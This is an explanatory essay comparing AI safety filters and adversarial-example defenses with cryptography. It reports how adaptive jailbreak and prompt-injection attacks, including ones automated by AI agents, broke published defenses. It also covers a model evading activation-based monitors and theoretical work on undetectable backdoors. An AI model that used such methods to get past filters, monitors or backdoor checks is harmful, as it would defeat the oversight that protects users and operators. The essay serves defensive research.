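People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's request.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defenses against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The percentages in the table are the share of test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded, unless otherwise noted.

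| Kind of defense | How it is supposed to work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defenses) | Added text restates the user's task or steers the model away from harmful answers | Over 95% |
| Training (3) | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate classifier looks for malicious text | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks (2) | A secret test reveals whether outside text has taken control | 95% for one; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for the other |

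No single attack worked best everywhere. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. With images, by contrast, a short program finds attacks far better than any person can. An automated attack's failure is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works for a language model than for an image classifier.

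MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. The search got past MELON in 76% of cases with no information about it. Knowing the design raised that to 95%, so most of the weakness was there before the attack became adaptive.

The study tested the twelve defenses on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The attackers could see the filters' confidence scores, which an operator can hide, and the team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Only one of the twelve, Google's Model Armor, is a proprietary commercial filter, and attacks got past it more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping careless or unskilled attackers.

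Adding more filters didn't solve the problem. Warren He and colleagues had already found the same for images in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), where they attacked Evans's image detector. Combinations of weak detectors were not much harder to fool than the individual detectors.

### AI agents as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested how well AI agents could automate them. They collected 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 cleaned-up versions written as exercises for students. They counted a defense as broken if an agent cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent on the published code broke 11 of the 51, and a different agent broke 18 of the 24 exercises, at a cost of at most a few dollars per defense.

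The agents struggled more with messy research code than with the defenses' ideas. None broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. The agents used models from early 2025. AI systems have since become much better at programming, so current agents would almost certainly score higher than 11.

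*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent general attack methods instead of attacking one defense at a time. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 existing methods and had it propose, test and revise new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model OpenAI released for use as a safety filter. The best existing method got 47.5% of 40 dangerous requests past the filter, and the agent's best method got 80% past it. Each attack could use at most 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations (about 2^58), fewer than the 2^60 that Carlini thinks a determined person can perform at home. The attacks required the filter's weights, which anyone can download.

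The other main target was Meta-SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. The agent developed its methods on three unrelated models and an unrelated task, and the best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. So the defense failed against an attack that nobody had designed for it. However, the agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, and did much worse without the library.

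Different teams have attacked Meta-SecAlign with very different results. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded in 2% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of cases on the same benchmark. *CoDeL* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, measured 18.9% with an automated adaptive attack built on that benchmark. These tests used different tasks and models of different sizes, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But when measured success rates against one defense vary this widely, a low rate may reflect little more than a weak attack. The automated attack succeeded against CoDeL's own defense in 8.1% of cases, which is promising but needs confirmation from people trying hard to break it.

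### Testing practice compared with cryptography

Designers in both fields test their own work, but a cipher's designers can also count on rivals to attack it. In machine learning, as Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers usually don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or ten at once, whereas cryptographers still publish small improvements to attacks on four rounds of AES. Designers of machine-learning defenses have even less incentive to break their own work because, as Carlini pointed out in 2020, someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. He also estimated that each major machine-learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them.

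Outsiders often can't test a published defense. When Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench, they found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code running for only 46. NIST, by contrast, required working code from everyone who entered the AES competition.

A paper accepted at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, claimed that its defense kept over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains that this is impossible because such an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than about 10%. He reduced the accuracy to zero by changing one line of code. The designers added a component that the paper hadn't mentioned, and he broke the new version with another one-line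 change, then broke their next repair the same way, whereas a single attack had settled the matter for HAWK.

Carlini has broken more than 30 published defenses, and he offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next one from a top security conference before he does. He saw no good reason why so few people competed with him, since hundreds had the necessary skills by 2024.

Broken defenses also remain in use as baselines, although outperforming one is weak evidence of robustness. CoDeL reports an attack success rate about 81% lower than PIGuard's, but PIGuard is one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues had broken a year earlier. Corrections are also slow to spread. Bunzel, who ranks models by their AutoAttack scores, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, but RobustBench had lowered that model's score to 73.10% after a better attack, which puts it in second place.

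*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, found that most researchers still tested defenses for AI agents only against fixed attacks. By autumn 2026, new defense papers were starting to include adaptive tests, although the attackers often got few attempts. *APEX* (2026), for example, optimizes attacks separately against each defense it compares, but one of its attacks gets at most five attempts per case. *RATION* (2026), which describes a system for limiting what agents may do, allows the attacker up to 200 runs per task. It tests only its own system this way, and warns that the results may make competing defenses look stronger than they are. It also includes one attack written by hand to target RATION, which did worse than the benchmark's generic attacks, so knowing the defense doesn't help much if the attack is poor. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual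 Prompt Injection* still described adaptive testing for agents that browse the web as limited in scope.

No experiment can cover every possible attacker, whether the target is AES or a learned defense. But cryptanalysts have kept attacking AES for 25 years, while researchers who publish a learned defense typically decide for themselves how many times to attack it.

### Would better testing be enough?

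There is a good case that most of these failures come from bad testing. Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defenses in 2020, so careful designers could have found the problems before publishing. Ciphers also fail often, and cryptographers got good ones by discarding those that broke. Tramèr and colleagues noted that some of the ideas they attacked might still have merit in another form. The designers of adversarial training checked for gradient masking, and their defense is the one that lasted. If every team tested that thoroughly, and conferences rewarded people for breaking defenses, weak defenses would disappear before anyone relied on them.

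That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't necessarily leave any strong defenses. Image researchers have already made much of this change. Adaptive tests went from rare to nearly universal in three years, and all thirteen defenses still failed. RobustBench then introduced a common test, and the best score rose from 44% to 74% in six years, mainly through larger networks and more training images. As with ciphers, better testing exposes more weak defenses but can't produce a strong one. After hundreds of attempts at this narrow problem, nobody has built a defense that a cryptographer would call strong. That includes adversarial training, whose best model fails on one attacked image in four.

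The evidence is less complete for language models because few people tested their defenses properly until recently. Nasr and colleagues thought that testing in 2025 was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier, so better testing has more room to help. CoDeL trains a defense against attacks that evolve along with it, much as adversarial training does. The experience with images suggests that this could bring real but partial robustness, although language-model defenses have no ε limit to train within.

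## Why a classifier lacks a cipher's security margin

A cipher's designers can add a round or lengthen the key and make an attack vastly harder, with little effect on users. Developers who enlarge a classifier or add another filter gain far less security. The two kinds of defense differ in what the defender keeps secret, how many inputs let an attacker succeed, how precisely success is defined, how outputs respond to small changes, and how much designers gain by combining weak parts. The last two differences explain most of the gap in security margin.

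### How many attempts an attacker needs

In a 2021 talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini gave a comparison he credited to Evans. Cryptographers try to hold an attacker's chance of success to 2^-128 and consider a scheme broken at 2^-127. For computer systems in general, the corresponding figures are 2^-32 and 2^-20. For machine learning they are 2^-1 and 2^0, so a defense counts as working if it fails half the time and as broken only if it always fails. In the keynote Carlini was drawing on, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) also described proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in system security, and "making progress?" in machine learning.

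The 2^-128 chance of guessing a 128-bit key comes from counting the possible keys, and it holds as long as no attack does better than guessing. A classifier's failure rate has to come from testing, which can't establish very small rates. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier lets through fewer than one attack in 2^32, a tester would need about 13 billion attempts without a single success. Even then, the result would cover only attacks like the ones in the test.

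If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A filter that passes 1% of attacks has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 500 attempts, and an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69. Someone who tries 2^64 different AES-128 keys finds the right one with probability 2^64/2^128 = 2^-64, or about one in 18 quintillion. Cutting the filter's pass rate to 0.1% raises the attacker's 69 attempts to about 690, while adding ten bits to the key multiplies the work of a key search by 1,024.

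The 1% figure is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate from Anthropic's own tests against an adaptive attacker and calls it a "meaningful risk". Published prompt-injection tests of Anthropic's models show that independence is less realistic. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the other two. Each percentage is the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within the stated number of attempts.

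| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Attackers did worse than the formula predicts in every row, probably because some cases fail after very few attempts while others withstand nearly all of them, so further attempts on a hard case add little. This helps a defender who has only hard cases to protect, but it helps less if the attacker can choose among many targets. Evans's 2019 lecture course describes an attack on a classifier trained to resist attacks. Fooling it on ten images out of a thousand took about 24,000 queries when the attackers picked images at random, but only about 20 when they started with those that looked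 easiest.

Opus 5's single-attempt attack success rate of 0.2% is about 2^-9, far better than the 2^-1 in Evans's comparison. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is progress, but even with a true failure rate of 2.3%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios. Such calculations are hard to make for other companies' models. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four AI developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts.

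### Limiting the number of attempts

A weak secret can be enough if the attacker gets few guesses. A bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, or about 13 bits, but a thief who gets three tries at a random PIN succeeds 0.03% of the time. An operator can similarly protect a filter with rate limits, account bans and monitoring. If the operator closes an account after five attempts, an attacker facing the 1% filter has a 4.9% chance of getting through.

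The same attacker with 100 accounts gets 500 attempts and is back to 99.3%. An operator who bans people quickly will also lose honest users, since a blocked prompt may come from a nurse asking about overdoses. Locking a card mostly avoids this problem because a wrong PIN is plainly wrong. Attackers can also practice on their own models, where the operator can't count their attempts. According to Evans, 63% of the images that attackers built this way fooled an undefended classifier of small photographs on the first try. Someone who hides instructions in a web page doesn't need an account.

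Limits on attempts are still worth having because they make attacks slower and more expensive and give the operator time to repair a weakness. But the protection then depends on an operator recognizing and responding to attackers, so it is no longer a static defense. AES protects a recorded message even if an attacker keeps the ciphertext for decades and tries keys on their own machines. If anyone can download a model's weights, no operator can limit attempts against it.

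### The secret

In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Rivest (1991) called machine learning and codebreaking "sister fields". A codebreaker with pairs of messages and ciphertexts is trying to learn an unknown function from examples. The key specifies one function from a known family, much as a model's weights do. The comparison only partly fits adversarial examples, which came two decades later, because someone attacking a classifier usually doesn't need to learn the function, only to find an input that the classifier mislabels.

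A cipher's users can do things attackers can't because they have the key. A classifier, by contrast, applies the same function to inputs from honest and hostile users, and its output depends only on the input. If a certain style of writing gets harmless medical questions past a filter, an attacker can use the same style.

Hiding the classifier doesn't give it a cipher's security margin. Evans's lectures describe attackers who could submit images and read the resulting scores but couldn't see the model. They began with images that fooled their own models, then used the scores to improve the ones that failed to fool the target. Against the undefended photograph classifier, they succeeded on 98% of images, with an average of 227 queries per success. Evans's 2018 keynote adds that attackers can evade malware detectors even if they learn only whether each file passed. An attacker in the chosen-plaintext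 game may also collect as many answers as their computing resources allow, but nobody knows how to use those answers to build a working substitute for AES.

Random choices by the defender help somewhat. Evans's group randomly varied its image detector's alarm threshold. The attackers then looked for images that passed three different thresholds at once. On average, they had to change the images 23% to 32% more than before, depending on which wrong answer they wanted. By comparison, one additional random bit in an AES key doubles the work of a key search.

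The missing key can only be part of the explanation. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has no key and anyone can compute every step of it, yet nobody has published a collision for the full function.

### One right key, many wrong images

Someone searching for an AES key needs one exact value, and a nearly correct key is no use. Rivest cites Shannon's unicity distance, the amount of ciphertext needed to determine the key uniquely. It equals the key's randomness in bits divided by the redundancy of the language, which Rivest puts at about 2.3 bits per letter of English. For a 128-bit key, that is about 56 letters. Once an attacker has intercepted that much ciphertext, only one key should decrypt it into readable English, but finding that key still takes computation.

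An attacker can fool an image classifier with any of an enormous number of images. In the main RobustBench test, an image consists of 3,072 color values, and the attacker can change each one by up to eight steps in either direction. That gives 17 choices per value, or about 2^12557 versions of a typical picture. If only one version in 2^128 fooled the classifier, finding one by blind guessing would be as hard as guessing a 128-bit AES key, but about 2^12429 versions would still fool it.

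According to Evans, every example in a space with thousands of dimensions is near a boundary between classes, and near almost every other class. Evans therefore calls the usual two-dimensional diagrams of classifiers misleading, because they show most examples far from the boundary. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a related result about any classifier whose inputs are spread evenly over certain high-dimensional spaces. For example, if the inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them, at least half of all inputs are within 120 bit changes of an error. A low error rate on ordinary inputs therefore guarantees very little about the inputs nearby. The result doesn't prove that every image classifier is fragile, because photographs are very different from random bits.

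Still, a problem can have many solutions that are all hard to find. There are 2^512 messages of 512 bits but only 2^256 possible SHA-256 fingerprints, so on average 2^256 of those messages share each fingerprint. SHA-256 has remained secure even though it has no secret key and so many collisions exist, so classifiers must have some further weakness.

### Deciding who won

Deciding whether the attacker has won the chosen-plaintext game takes no judgment, because the challenger knows which message it encrypted. Evans proposed a definition of adversarial examples that is nearly as clear when a computer can check an input's real behavior, B. A changed input x′ is adversarial if the classifier gives it the label the attacker wants and B(x′) is the same as B(x), the behavior of the original input.

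A computer can run a file to test whether it is malicious. Evans's group made random changes to malicious PDF files, opened them in a vulnerable version of Adobe Reader on an isolated machine, and kept the ones that still did harm but that the detector rated less malicious. A single change, inserting a piece of another document, was enough to disguise 162 of 500 malicious files. Having an exact definition of malicious behavior made the attackers' search easy to automate but did not help the detector.

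For a photograph of a cat, B is whatever people see, and researchers use the ε limit as a stand-in. Carlini illustrated how poorly such stand-ins can track visual similarity, using altered images that were all the same distance from the original by a standard measure. For a harmful request, there is no accepted stand-in. The definition would also have to specify which requests the filter must allow, because a useless filter that blocks everything would otherwise count as perfectly secure.

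Nobody can state a prompt filter's security margin, because what counts as a successful attack is only vaguely defined. Cryptanalysts can report that they have broken seven of AES's ten rounds because they and cipher designers agree on what a break is. A developer whose filter stopped 99% of last month's attacks has no comparable way to say how close it is to failing. Vague definitions don't explain why defenses fail against malware or small image changes, however, since attackers beat those defenses even though the rules were exact.

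### Similar inputs, similar answers

Rivest noted that the functions used in ciphers don't normally have good approximations. In a sound cipher, decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces noise, and changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the ciphertext. The attacker can't tell an almost correct guess from a completely wrong one, and so can't improve a guess step by step.

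Older ciphers lacked this property. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another, which gives 26!, or about 2^88, possible keys. That is more than Carlini thinks a nation could search, yet people solve these ciphers with a pencil as newspaper puzzles. A partly correct key gives partly readable text, so the solver can work in stages. Rivest mentions first finding which symbols stand for vowels, then working out which vowel each one is.

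A trained model has to give similar answers to similar inputs, or it would be useless on new photographs. This gives the attacker a direction to search in. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 color values, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. If an attacker changes each value by a tiny amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift in the sum is about 55 times the effect of one change, roughly the square root of 3,072. If the attacker chooses each direction to match the sign of its weight, all the effects add up, and the shift is 3,072 times the effect of one change. Following the gradient is therefore about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Over small distances, real networks often behave enough like a weighted sum for this attack to work.

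Five-round AES-128 is a shortened version of AES-128 with the same secret key length and the same security game. As with the full cipher, a few known messages are enough to leave only one right key. An attacker can still break it in about 2^16 steps, because five rounds leave patterns to follow. So the first three differences aren't enough to make a defense strong, even in combination. The cipher also has to remove any information an attacker could use to tell whether a guess was close.

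In his paper, Rivest also suggested using learning methods to break ciphers. He described one mode of encryption in which someone who learned a 99% accurate approximation could decrypt 99% of the message bits. He concluded that designers should avoid functions known to be easy to learn, and he wondered whether the gradient methods used to train neural networks might help codebreakers. According to TII's *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text* (2021), researchers made little progress in applying machine learning to cryptography until 2019. That year Aron Gohr used neural networks in an attack on 11 of the 22 rounds of Speck32/64, a very small cipher from the NSA. The gradient methods that easily fool undefended classifiers have not broken any full-strength modern cipher.

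Generalizing from examples doesn't have to make a classifier fragile. People learn to recognize cats by seeing other cats, and changes within the usual ε limits rarely confuse them. They may not be completely immune. The Cognitive Revolution interview mentions an experiment in which images designed to fool models misled people more often than other equally distorted images did. Cryptographic theory implies that some functions can't be learned efficiently, but not that every function a model can learn is easy to fool. Similarity gives the attacker an efficient way to search, and a better model could leave fewer adversarial examples to find. Adversarial training has reduced their number somewhat, but hasn't brought classifiers close to a cipher's security margin.

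Carlini pointed out that classifiers have trouble even without an attacker, when their data simply comes from a new source, such as a different collection of photographs. A cipher has to be secure for any message, including one an attacker chose.

### Stacked rounds and stacked filters

Carlini told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that block ciphers are strong because they have many layers, and an attacker can get past only a few of them. He thought layers of detectors around a model were worth exploring for the same reason, but he warned that a fundamentally different attack might get past all of them at once.

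Cipher rounds and stacked filters work differently, however. Each round of a cipher scrambles the previous round's output and mixes in secret key material, and the attacker sees only the final result. They can't defeat round three, check that it worked and move on to round four. Stacked filters usually examine the same text or image, and the attacker needs only one input that passes them all.

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2017 paper by Warren He and colleagues, shows how easily an attacker can search for such an input. They combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately into a single function, which used the highest alarm score, and ran an ordinary gradient attack on it. Fooling the undefended classifier required an average change of 0.11 on their scale. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors required 0.18, which was still too small to notice. They suggest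 that shared weaknesses made this easier. Of the images they built to fool one of the detectors, 96% also fooled another, though only 21% of the images built to fool that second detector also fooled the first.

#### How much a second filter adds

If two filters miss a share p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

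*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives this formula for filters that examine the same input. The usual argument for stacking filters assumes that ρ is zero, so the rates multiply.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether layers of defense fail independently, using 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. By Yang's measure, the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. Combining one of the judges with a list of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better. The list missed 13.4% of the actions alone, but only 1.3% got past both it and the judge, almost exactly the rate that independence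 predicts.

So layers that work in different ways can add nearly their full value, at least when nobody is trying to fool them. Yang didn't test against an adaptive attacker and warns that someone who knows the patterns can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the pattern list missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar collection.

Using different language models can be a poor substitute for using different methods. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a second judge, trained from the same model as the first but with a different random starting point, added only 0.11 to the effective number of judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models tend to overlap more, even when the models come from different companies. Replacing each judge with a better one may therefore reduce the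 benefit of having two.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers to test seven safeguards around a small open model. With no safeguard, one attack got answers to 74% of 100 harmful requests. A separate classifier reduced that to 3%, another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the computing power, got 19% of the requests past the same classifier. Where there was enough data to compare, more attacks got through the full set of safeguards than the researchers had predicted from testing each one alone.

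In that experiment, the failures of any two safeguards were not noticeably more correlated than the successes of two separate attack runs on the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. This kind of overlap hurts the defender as much as overlap from a shared flaw, but adding a different kind of filter may not remove it.

#### What stacking costs

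Every filter also blocks some harmless requests. Forty independent filters that each missed 10.5% of attacks would have a combined miss rate below 2^-128. But if each also independently blocked 1% of harmless requests, together they would block about a third of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and set each adjustable one to block only 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. Together, the seven refused 83% of the harmless prompts in their test. Adding rounds to AES makes it slower, but it still decrypts every message correctly.

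Stacking detectors can also make an attack less useful to the attacker. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, described an experiment in which a model had to write database queries without setting off detectors that monitored its internal activity. The model evaded a single detector with almost no loss in query quality. It could also evade detectors on every layer of the network, but then its queries were bad. A stack that ruins the attacker's result may be good enough for some purposes, even if it never detects the attack.

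Adding layers doesn't always add much security in cryptography either. Encrypting a message twice with DES, using two separate 56-bit keys, seems to require an attacker to search 2^112 combinations. But an attacker with a known message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under every possible first key, decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key, and look for matches between the two sets of results. This takes about 2^57 operations, only twice the work of trying every key for a single DES encryption, though it also requires a very large table. Cryptographers attacked combinations of weak steps and learned which ones multiply an attacker's work. Most developers who stack filters have assumed that each filter multiplies the attacker's work, without measuring whether it does.

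### Is the missing theory still to come?

In the talk where he compared success rates, Carlini asked whether adversarial machine learning was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, a few years before AES. He answered "maybe not" and claimed that the field was "pre-Shannon", citing the success rates, the poor measures of similarity and the failures under natural changes in the source of the data.

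The label still leaves room for hope, because cryptography itself took about 50 years to get from Shannon's theory to AES. Evans made a similar point using the example of alchemists, who had a clear goal, careful experiments and a false theory. They never made gold, but their work led to modern chemistry.

There is reason to doubt that machine-learning security will follow the same history as cryptography. Shannon could define secrecy without considering what messages mean, because an attacker who learns nothing about a message learns nothing about its meaning. A theory of prompt filters would have to account for meaning, because a filter has to sort requests by what they mean. It would also have to explain how a function can respond smoothly to harmless differences without showing an attacker which changes help an attack. Ciphers never have to do both. A theory for narrower tasks with exact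 rules, such as resisting small changes to an image, seems much more likely.

Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that his median prediction was that models would stay about as easy to attack as they were then, and that developers would have to build systems that tolerate the models' mistakes. The results for Opus 5 suggest that he was too pessimistic about prompt injection, where failure rates have fallen considerably. But this improvement came from better training and testing, and nobody has yet found an equivalent of adding a round to a cipher.

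## What cryptographic theory proves about robust learning

Cryptographers have proved several theorems about when a classifier can withstand an attacker, assuming that certain problems are computationally hard. In some, a robust classifier exists, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. In others, an attacker can fool the classifier only by forging a digital signature, which is assumed to be just as impractical. The researchers invented the learning tasks to fit the proofs, so the theorems show what is possible in principle but not what happens with photographs and written requests.

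### Functions that nobody can learn

A function can be easy to compute and still impossible to learn from examples in any reasonable time. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved this in 1989 under cryptographic assumptions, two years before Rivest compared machine learning with codebreaking. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a version of this result that uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that nobody without the key can efficiently tell apart from a random one. The first bit of an AES encryption should behave this way.

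Suppose a learner sees a million random blocks, each labeled with the first bit of its AES encryption under one secret key, and has to predict the label of a new block. If the labels came from coin flips, no learner could be right more than half the time on average. If a learner reached 60% on the AES labels, anyone could use it to tell AES from a random function, which contradicts the assumption that the two can't feasibly be told apart. The general theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and can be used to build pseudorandom functions.

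The theorem involves no attacker and can't explain adversarial examples by itself. Image classifiers learn to label ordinary photographs very well, so the puzzle is why they fail on slightly altered ones.

### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations for why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. A robust classifier may not exist. Finding one may take too many training examples, or it may take too much computation. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They counted the robustness of human vision as evidence against the first explanation.

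They also proved a theorem that counts against the second explanation, a shortage of training data. If a family of classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can find one nearly as good by choosing the member that makes the fewest errors on the training examples under the worst allowed changes. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the family's size, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles it. But networks with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each form a family of 2^160,000,000 members, for which the theorem guarantees success only with more than 100 million examples. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind RobustBench's main test, has 50,000 training images, so a shortage of data could still be part of the problem in practice.

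Their main theorem supports the computational explanation. They built a task by starting with random noise and picking some directions at random. Along only those directions, they replaced the noise with two well-separated patterns, one for each class, that match many of the noise's simple statistics. An extra coordinate reveals the label, so learning a non-robust classifier is easy. A robust classifier also exists, but it has to use the hidden directions.

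The theorem covers learners that have no access to individual examples. Each of their queries returns a slightly inaccurate average over the data, a setting known as the statistical query model. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, fits this model because it relies on gradients averaged over many examples. Any such learner needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that withstands even tiny changes. The model excludes some methods, such as comparing a new input with its nearest training example. Bubeck and colleagues believed their task was hard for those methods too, but they couldn't prove it.

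Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to every efficient learner by adding a cryptographic assumption. They assumed that nobody can efficiently recognize which numbers are remainders of squares after division by a large number N without knowing the two secret primes that multiply to N. One of their classes consists of random bit strings, and the other consists of the outputs of a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Under the assumption, only someone who knows the primes can efficiently tell these outputs from random bits. An extra coordinate again reveals the label to an ordinary learner.

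Bubeck and colleagues claimed that someone who knows the primes could classify efficiently even after an attacker made changes about as large as the inputs themselves. But Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that the fast classifier has to try every set of changes the attacker might have made, so it stays fast only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits.

They closed the gap with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after damage. With AES as the pseudorandom function, their task looks like this:

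1. Pick a secret key. For each example, draw a random block and compute the first bit of its encryption.
2. For class 0, write down the block followed by that bit. For class 1, write down the block followed by the opposite bit.
3. Encode the result with the error-correcting code, and put the class label in front as one extra bit.

The first bit of every ordinary input gives its class, so a learner can classify these inputs perfectly by reading that bit. If an attacker overwrites it with a 0, no efficiently trained classifier can do better than guessing, because it would have to predict AES without the key. Someone who knows the key can correct the changed bits, compute the overwritten bit and answer correctly, even if the attacker changes an eighth of all the bits. This theorem also assumes only that one-way functions exist.

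The extra bit is an extreme case of a clue that predicts the label well but is easy to destroy. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that real classifiers depend on such clues, which would explain why one altered image often fools several models. The similarity is limited, because nobody has found anything like a secret key that determines the labels of real photographs.

Degwekar and colleagues also proved results about two classification tasks. In the first, no fast robust classifier exists, even for someone who knows everything about the task, although a slow one does. The proof needs a function that is hard to compute on typical inputs, but no cryptographic assumption. In the second, based on learning with errors or a similar problem, a learner can generate realistic new examples of both classes but can't classify them robustly. So a model that can generate convincing pictures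 won't necessarily be able to recognize altered ones.

### Would photographs hide a cipher?

Degwekar and colleagues also asked whether such tasks are likely to arise in practice. They showed that if an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient learner can find one, then one-way functions exist, and so does symmetric cryptography. If the task has certain additional properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

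The argument starts with examples of both classes after an attacker has altered them. A robust classifier can still separate the two collections, so they must differ, but no efficient learner can, so they look the same to anyone with limited computing power. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from any two such collections. Degwekar and colleagues called this a "win-win" because either researchers can find a robust classifier quickly or they get a new way to build one-way functions.

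They would be very surprised if natural tasks such as classifying images produced one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption. They therefore offered an optimistic reading, in which efficient methods for training robust image classifiers exist but nobody has found them yet. This reading rests on their judgment about natural tasks, which the theorem does not prove. The theorem also counts a task as hard to learn robustly only if a single efficient attacker can defeat every efficiently trained classifier. A task could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

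The RobustBench results support their doubt. In the invented tasks, every efficient learner does no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% accuracy, while the best model gets 74% under attack. That task therefore isn't hard in the extreme sense the theorems describe, at least within the usual ε limit. The theorems also can't explain why the figure is 74% instead of 94%, because they only distinguish polynomial time from anything slower, and near-perfect accuracy from guessing.

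An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues also shows that a network's failure to be robust is weak evidence that the task is computationally hard to solve robustly. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. The networks learned the wrong rule and had adversarial examples near most points. Yet, as Bubeck and colleagues noted, an easy computation, measuring a point's distance from the center, solves the task robustly.

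### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Hardness can also protect a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate in every test but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can make a tiny change to any application and get whatever decision they want.

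One of their theorems applies to every kind of classifier, but it assumes the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient tester without the key can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Another theorem shows that the bank can't detect the backdoor even with much more access, including the full set of weights and the training data. This theorem covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. For the first type, it assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and for the second, that finding a planted pattern in random data is hard.

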